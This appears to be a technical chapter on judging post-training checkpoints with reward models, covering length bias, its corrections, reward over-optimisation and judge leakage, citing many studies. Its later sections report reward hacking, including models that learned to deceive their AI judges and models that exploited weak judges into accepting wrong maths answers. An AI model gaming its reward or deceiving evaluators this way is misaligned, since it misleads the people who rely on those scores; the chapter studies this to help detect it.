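where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the first score relative to the second, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

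The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that preference comparisons can therefore determine a reward only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt. If a checkpoint averages 4 on poetry prompts and 1 on coding prompts, those averages don't show that it is better at poetry than at coding. Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts avoids this problem, because any shift applies to both answers and cancels out.

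The size of the difference between two answers' scores only predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. An overconfident reward model might score two answers 1 point apart, which predicts a 73% preference, when people would split 60–40.

Scores from two reward models share no scale, even if both models rank answers in the same order. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same length penalty to eight reward models, subtracting 0.001 points per character, so that an answer 1,000 characters longer lost 1 more point. The paper used the reward models to compare answers from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and measured how much win rates varied when models answered concisely, normally or at length. With Eurus-RM-7B, the variation was 37.8% both before and after the penalty. With InternLM2-7B, the same penalty was strong enough to lower the correlation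 between the resulting ranking of models and AlpacaEval 2's ranking from 0.89 to 0.72. A gain of 2 points from one reward model may therefore mean less than a gain of 0.5 from another.

### Mean reward and the share of prompts improved

Once the team has scored both checkpoints on the same prompts, it can report the mean change in score or the share of prompts on which the score rose. These two measures can favor different checkpoints. Suppose the changes from the first checkpoint to the second on five prompts are +0.2, +0.3, +0.1, +0.2 and −3.0. The score rose on 80% of the prompts, but the mean score fell by 0.44.

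The team could also convert each change into a predicted preference with the Bradley–Terry formula and average the results. The five changes become 55%, 57%, 52%, 55% and 5%, for an average of 45%. This is the reward model's equivalent of an AlpacaEval win rate, with the first checkpoint as the baseline. The conversion limits how much one prompt can affect the average, since a change of −30 instead of −3 would lower it by only about 1 more percentage point.

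Someone should read the fifth answer to find out why it lost 3 points, because the reason determines which figure is the better guide. If the second checkpoint refused a reasonable request, the fall in the mean is a useful warning. If the reward model gave too low a score to an unusual but good answer, the scores on the other four prompts are more informative.

A small length bias can greatly change the share of prompts improved. When the two checkpoints' answers are about equally good, a bonus of 0.1 for the longer answer adds at most 0.1 to the mean, but it can make the checkpoint that writes more score higher on most of the near-ties.

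### How much of a reward gain comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. Most later corrections for length start from their results. They trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs, then used each one to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO.

The first set, WebGPT, has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. The second, Stack, has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. The third, RLCD, has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote them under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful, and no person labelled them.

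| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Gain in average score from PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

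The correlations are averages over groups of eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain them. On WebGPT, people only slightly preferred longer answers, yet length accounted for roughly half of the variation in the reward model's scores within a group. The reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred in only 61.5% of pairs, so it had learned little from their votes, and much of what it had learned was to favour longer answers.

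For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues sorted all answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket they subtracted the average score before training from the average score after it. The weighted average of these differences is the *non-length reward gain*:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

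$n_b$ is the number of answers from both models in bucket $b$, and $N$ is the total across all buckets. The rest of the gain comes from answers moving into buckets of longer answers, which score higher.

The team could do the same for its two checkpoints. Suppose each has answered 100 prompts, with the results below.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 answers, average 1.0 | 20 answers, average 2.0 | 1.2 |
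| After | 20 answers, average 1.1 | 80 answers, average 2.1 | 1.9 |

The average score rose by 0.7, but by only 0.1 within each length bucket. The gain not explained by length is therefore 0.1, or 14% of the total.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is rough because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it, so few buckets held enough of both to compare. When Singhal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, answers grew only to 120 tokens and the non-length share was 15%. The buckets also compare answers to different prompts, and reward-model training doesn't ensure that scores are comparable across prompts. On Stack, answers were already near the maximum length before PPO, which left less room to raise the score by writing more.

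Nor is the other 98% all bias, since some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher scores.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared the resulting models with the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset. Each cell below gives the win rate against the starting model, followed by the average length in tokens.

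| Source of the answers | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length alone, without the penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

In all three cases, rewarding length alone, regardless of whether answers were correct, matched within the margin of error the results of training with a reward model learned from thousands of preferences.

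Even if the judge favours length, that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the longest of eight ordinary answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-trained model won 56% with only 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model matters. Repetition and padding are improbable under the starting model, so describing things more fully may be the way to write more with the smallest penalty. The results without the penalty fit this explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, where the answers became much longer and did worse. No people judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would have found them better.

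To find the source of the length preference, the researchers tracked the reward model's score difference on each training pair over successive passes through the data. The difference stayed close to zero on most pairs, so the model learned almost nothing from them. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, including in most of the cases where it was wrong. It seems to have learned to prefer longer answers from a small number of easy pairs in which the longer answer won, and then applied that rule everywhere.

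### Changing the training data

If the preferred answers in the training data are usually longer, removing some pairs can correct the imbalance. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference and discarded some from the larger groups, so that preferred answers were 20 tokens longer as often as they were 20 tokens shorter, and likewise for other differences. They also tried adding artificial pairs, in which a rejected answer to the right prompt is labeled better than a preferred answer to a different prompt. These pairs train the reward model to take relevance into account. Each cell in the table gives the reward model's accuracy and the correlation of its scores with length.

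| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT but left the reward model's accuracy barely above chance. On RLCD it lowered accuracy by 7 points and hardly changed the correlation. Balancing succeeded only on Stack, where a model trained with PPO on the balanced reward wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203) and beat the model trained on the original reward 57% of the time, according to the simulated judge. Adding mismatched pairs reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, but did not eliminate it on any of them.

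A reward model can learn to prefer longer answers even from data that seem to favour shorter ones. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used 80,000 training pairs in which the preferred answers averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, prompts included. Their ordinary reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.53 on a separate benchmark. The data could still have favoured length, because a few very long rejected answers could raise the rejected average even if the longer answer won in most pairs.

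### Separating length during training

Instead of changing the data, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). The sum of the two has to predict people's preferences, and extra terms in the loss push length into the second output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\ln\sigma\big(\Delta r^Q + \Delta r^L\big)}_{\text{predict preferences}} + \underbrace{|\rho(r^Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r^L, \text{length})}_{\text{separate length}} + \underbrace{|w_Q \cdot w_L|}_{\text{keep outputs distinct}}$$

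Here $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weights that produce the quality and length outputs. After training, the developers discard the length output and use only $r^Q$. The length output accounts for the part of people's preferences that length predicts, so the quality output is less likely to learn it.

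On conversations from the OpenAssistant project, the Kendall correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on the others.

Those accuracies also show that the quality output still favours longer answers. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The published figures imply that the ordinary reward model scored it higher in about 78% of them and *ODIN* in about 73%. The correlation was close to zero because it pools answers to all prompts, whereas each test pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

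Eight students compared answers of similar length from models trained on the *ODIN* reward and models trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty. They preferred the *ODIN* models at all three lengths tested. Their instructions listed brevity among the criteria, which could have influenced the result.

Li and colleagues object that a correlation detects only straight-line relationships, and a score could depend on length in other ways. Their method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. The reward model's preference should carry as much information as possible about the answers, and as little as possible about which answer is longer:

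$$\max\; I(\text{preference};\, \text{prompt and answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, \text{which is longer})$$

The researchers can't calculate either quantity directly, so they use the ordinary preference loss for the first. For the second, they train a small classifier to predict which answer is longer from the reward model's internal representation of the pair, and they train the reward model to make that prediction harder.

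The method reduced the correlation with length only from 0.53 to 0.47, although that was the lowest of the methods compared. It worked much better on formatting. After training on data that contained deliberately mislabelled pairs, an ordinary reward model scored an answer in bold above the same answer in plain text 89% of the time, and the corrected model did so 51% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.2% across nine benchmarks after training on the corrected reward, against 63.3% with a widely used open reward model. Because the length correlation changed so little, part of that gain may come from something other than length.

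### Correcting scores after training

Someone who downloads a reward model usually can't retrain it. Huang and colleagues correct the scores afterwards, on the assumption that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x, y) = r^*(x, y) + b(\text{length}(y))$$

The method estimates $b$ by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many answers as a function of length, using local regression. At each length it fits a line mainly to answers of similar length, and gives less weight to answers whose scores are far from the curve. It then corrects each answer's score by subtracting the curve's value at that answer's length. The method needs no human labels and takes 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on an ordinary processor.

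They tested the correction on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on average, and the worst result was a loss of about 1 point. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. They also had eight reward models rank the 184 models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The correction brought all eight rankings closer to Arena's ranking from February 2024. It brought six of them closer to the August ranking, which covered more models, and moved the other two further from it.

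The method assumes that longer answers are no better on average, so it can underrate them, as AlpacaEval's regression can. Huang and colleagues therefore let users subtract only part of the curve, but users can't tell from the data how much of the curve is bias.

The curve also pools answers to different prompts, which can create a bias where there was none. Suppose two answers to a request to convert miles to kilometres have 100 and 200 characters, and both score 1. Two answers to a request for a travel plan have 1,000 and 1,100 characters, and both score 3. The reward model doesn't favour the longer answer to either prompt. But a straight line through all four points rises by 0.22 per 100 characters, and subtracting it makes the shorter answer to each prompt score higher. The slope comes from the difference between the two prompts' scores, which reward-model training doesn't determine.

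Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in practice when they applied the method to five reward models. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model keeps the highest-scoring one. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. A team that corrects its own scores should therefore check the correlation within each prompt as well as the pooled one.

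Two methods from 2026 work inside the reward model instead. In most reward models, the last step is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h + c$, where $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, $w$ holds the weights, and $c$ is a constant. If $p$ is the direction in which $h$ tends to move as answers get longer, scaled to length 1, its contribution can be reduced:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

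With $\lambda = 1$, the contribution disappears. *One Bias After Another* finds $p$ by having a language model make correct answers to mathematics problems wordier and averaging the change in $h$. In a best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval's prompts, with directions fitted to other prompts from the same benchmark, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-controlled win rate of the selected answers rose for four of five reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell by less than 1 point.

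*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares several such edits in advance, for features such as length, formatting, confidence and flattery. For each new set of answers, the method picks the edits for the features that most affect the scores, and it doesn't require data on which answers people preferred. Training Qwen3-4B on an unedited reward model increased its average answer from 274 to 331 words. With the edited version, the average rose only to 285, and a judge rated the quality slightly higher. For Llama 3.2 3B, the edited reward model shortened the average answer from 301 to 291 words, and the judge rated quality the same as with the unedited one.

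### Length bias in recent reward models

Newer reward models still have length biases, but some are now biased toward short answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five newer models on sets of three answers to the same mathematics problem: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a correct one expanded to about 480. If length didn't affect the scores, a reward model would score the expanded answer above the wrong one as often as it scored the short correct answer above the wrong one.

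All five failed this test. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, could not tell correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when it was much longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose the wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for length, and the paper suggests they overcorrected. Lengthening the correct answers may also have made some of them harder to follow, in which case part of the penalty would be fair.

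The direction of the bias can depend on the prompts. Scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models and the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time, had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length across that benchmark's varied prompts. A reward model's bias on one kind of request may not carry over to another, so a team should test its model on prompts like its own.

*BiasReducer* includes a harder test, built from Arena votes in which length or formatting favoured the answer the voter rejected. The five reward models agreed with the voter 20% to 51% of the time, averaging 33%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Selecting pairs this way makes low scores likely, and the test doesn't show how often such pairs occur in ordinary use. A fair reward model and one biased towards short, plain answers would both do well, so the test can't distinguish them. After Liu and colleagues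 edited the models, average agreement rose to 51%.

Language models trained as reward models may have less length bias than those only prompted to judge, but the evidence is limited. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four models judge 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Researchers had already compared the same pairs. After accounting for citations and content, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 strongly preferred longer answers. Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one of the four trained as a reward model, had almost no length preference, and neither did the researchers. Skywork-Critic picks the better answer instead of scoring each one, so the result may not apply to ordinary reward models.

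Citation count strongly affected Skywork-Critic's choices. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, its chance of winning fell by 12.8 percentage points with Skywork-Critic as the judge, compared with 3.5 with the human researchers.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects scores for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. If a developer removes the reward for one feature and then trains a model on the corrected score, the model may exploit another feature instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

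They demonstrated it by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a length penalty. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They trained four copies of the model at each of three penalty settings. At the strongest setting, each additional 100 tokens lowered the score by 8 points.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
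|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions, answered freely | 56% | 41% |

In the third row, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence and accuracy stayed the same after training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not fall, so a team that checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the correction worked.

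A likely reason is that phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add length, so a length penalty lowers the score of answers that contain them. Reward models also already tend to favour confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, adding an expression of doubt to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by about 23 points on average. The rise in stated confidence was small, though, and may not explain the whole 15-point fall in accuracy. The penalty could also have removed reasoning that the model needed to reach the right answer.

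Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers quality. The proof uses four different starting models with the same corrected reward model and the same test answers. All four cases get identical test scores, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each answer. But training produces a real improvement in the first case, an improvement with a new bias in the second, and overcorrection in the fourth, while in the third one bias replaces another. The outcome depends on which answers the starting model can easily produce, and a fixed test set doesn't contain that information.

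A review of 30 published papers on reducing bias in preference training found that none reported enough to rule out substitution, in which reducing one bias causes others to grow. Twelve measured improvements in model results after training or selection but did not check for growth in other biases. The review recommends using the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the resulting answers.

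The same risk exists on a smaller scale when a team uses the score only to choose between checkpoints. A team that tries twenty data mixes and keeps the checkpoint with the highest length-corrected reward is selecting for whatever the reward model favours besides length. Comparing stated confidence and factual accuracy between the first and last checkpoints would show whether this has happened.

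## When the score was also the training target

Suppose the team trained its second checkpoint on scores from a reward model and then evaluated it with the same reward model. If the training worked at all, the score had to rise, so the rise is weak evidence that the answers got better. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With enough training, the score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

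The more closely training was tied to a score, the weaker that score is as evidence. The problem is worst when a team uses the same reward model for training and evaluation. A second reward model is somewhat better, but if it was trained on the same preference pairs, it probably learned some of the same mistakes. If an AI model labelled the pairs, a judge from the same model family may share its biases. The problem is mildest when the team never trained on a benchmark but used it to choose between checkpoints.

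### Why a high score exaggerates quality

A reward score can be thought of as true quality plus an error. Picking answers with high scores therefore also picks answers with large positive errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and follow normal distributions:

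$$\text{expected gain in quality} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is expected to be only 1 point better than the mean answer. Selecting for the score still helps, since expected quality always rises with the score.

Quality can fall if the reward model's errors grow as optimisation continues. A reward model learns from ordinary answers, and training can produce answers unlike any of them. For example, in *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model on a length-biased score. It first did better than a model trained on correct answers, then lost the gain.

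Optimising a score doesn't always make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. The ranking is still perfect, so choosing the highest-scoring answer can't do harm. The risk depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answers that optimisation produces.

### Gao's experiment with a "gold" reward model

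Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and his co-authors replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

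They used PPO and best-of-n selection, and measured how far each had moved the model from its starting point by the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it depends only on $n$:

$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{KL}$, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

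A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means the improvement fades sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. As an example with invented values, suppose best-of-n has $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and a proxy score of $1.2d$. Gao and colleagues did find that proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

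| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

True quality peaks at the best of 147 answers. By 60,000 answers it has fallen back to about its level with 4, although the proxy score has nearly quadrupled. A team that sees only the proxy score can't tell whether it has passed the peak. The proxy score rises a lot whether the team goes from 16 answers to 1,000, which improves quality slightly, or from 16 to 10,000, which makes it worse.

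One prompt in the experiment was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a confused one about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too.

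Larger proxies and more training data both reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Optimising a larger language model didn't make the problem worse, since the gold scores of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at a given distance, so the penalty doesn't make the reward score more trustworthy.

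The main limitation is that the gold model is another reward model rather than a person. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores tend to correlate with one another. If the proxy and gold models share mistakes, actual quality could start to decline before the gold score does.

### More data, better reward models and DPO

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models: a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much more improvement a team can get by collecting more comparisons. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

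$$\sqrt{\min(K, \ln M)}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the team allows and $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once $K$ passes roughly $\ln M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation.

The highest gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, increased from 600 to 300,000. If the curve continues, a second gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, and on that curve the same gain would take 150 million. Either way, collecting more data would improve the score slowly. The experiment used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, without training a model.

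A reward model's accuracy on a test set only roughly predicts how well it will work as an optimisation target. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. A proxy's accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation with the quality of the optimised answers of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to very different degrees of over-optimisation.

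DPO trains no separate reward model but is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates with GPT-4 as the judge and found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. For methods that use a reward model, retraining it on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round brings a smaller improvement.

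### AlpacaFarm's check with people

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with human labels. They trained separate reward models on labels from three sources: crowd-workers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and a single GPT-4 prompt. They optimised models against each reward model using PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. Each source also judged the models optimised against its reward model, though the simulated pool did so without the random flips.

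When crowd-workers or the simulated pool judged the outputs, the win rate rose with the reward score up to a point and then fell. When the single GPT-4 prompt was used instead, the win rate never fell, so a team relying on that prompt would have concluded that it could safely optimise for much longer. The prompt also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, which contradicted the human results.

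Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels produce worse reward models, which are easier to over-optimise. One annotator's label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time among human annotators, 43% in the simulated pool with randomly flipped labels, and 10% with the GPT-4 prompt. When they varied the pool's design, they found that the random flips caused most of the effect.

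The simulated labels also show why an evaluator shouldn't supply the training data. PPO on these labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% with the simulated judges, but with human judges it fell from 44% to 43%.

### Over-optimisation in current post-training

The same pattern appears when developers use a language model as the judge during training, as many now do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate its grades, then trained three other models against these smaller judges. Most of the trained models eventually got the highest possible grade from their training judge, while their grades from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger training judges led to a higher peak and delayed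 the fall but didn't prevent it.

Training with judges that reasoned before grading seemed to solve the problem, because the gold judge's grades kept rising too. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing what the user asked. One of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also beat the baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company, so the judges were not completely unrelated. Length correction doesn't reliably catch such failures. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a content-free output reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

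In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini judging its answers against a list of criteria for each question. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, grade answers to a separate set of health questions. Claude's score for these answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced that fall to 16 points.

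Mathematics gives a clearer test because the correct answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems and based their reward on whether a judge, without seeing the correct answer, thought the final answer was correct. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

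| Training judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The weakest judges came to accept nearly everything as the model lost its ability to solve the problems. Accuracy stayed flat with the best judge, but this is harder to interpret because training this small model on true correctness produced no clear gain either. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on true correctness raised its accuracy by about 5 points, while 150 steps of training with the best judge left its accuracy unchanged.

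### Reward models and judges with shared ancestry

A team could train on one reward model and evaluate with another, which helps if the two make different mistakes. But two reward models trained on the same preference pairs can learn the same length bias, so a second model trained on different people's votes is a better check. Earlier experiments cited by Aouad and colleagues found that averaging several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it.

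An AI judge can have a similar connection to the training data when it is related to the model that produced the data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of this relationship. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, the students, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

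Their *preference leakage score* compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with its average win rate from both teachers. If each student gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The table gives the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Connection between the judge and the training data | Leakage score |
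|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative from the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

Labelling pairs caused much less leakage than writing answers, but the smaller amount can still matter. If two students are equally good, a score of 5.2% means that the two judges' win rates for the same student differ by about 5 points, which is more than the 3-point gain in the team's paired comparison.

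Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and every pair with high leakage included Gemini. The size of the effect may therefore depend on how differently the two judges evaluate responses. The main experiment had no human votes, so it doesn't show which judge was closer to people's preferences.

The students seem to pick up their teachers' style. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no safe threshold. A team that fine-tunes on a mixture of public datasets should therefore find out which models wrote or labelled them before choosing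 a judge.

### Choosing checkpoints by their benchmark result

A benchmark that played no part in training can still become a target if the team uses it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose the team compares twenty checkpoints whose true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, and chance adds an error with the same standard deviation to each result. On average, the highest result will be about 2.6 points above the mean. Because chance and true differences contribute equally to the spread, half of that lead is due to chance, and the chosen checkpoint's reported win rate is about 1.3 points too high. If all the checkpoints were equally good, the highest result would still be about 1.9 points above the mean.

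In Wang's experiment, the largest average gain in accuracy with any training judge was 3.7 points, at step 40 with one of the 12 combinations of model and judge. But one standard error was about 3.4 points, and Wang measured accuracy 20 to 25 times during each run. Someone who reported only the best checkpoint could have presented chance variation as progress.

The winner is still the team's best choice, but the team should measure its win rate on prompts that weren't used to select it. New prompts won't remove the judge's biases, so the team also needs a different judge.

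### Signs of over-optimisation during training

The team can look for over-optimisation by saving checkpoints throughout training and scoring each one with both the training reward and a measure that had no role in training, such as an unrelated judge, a test of constraints that a program can check, or a sample of human comparisons. The warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising after the other measure has levelled off or started to fall.

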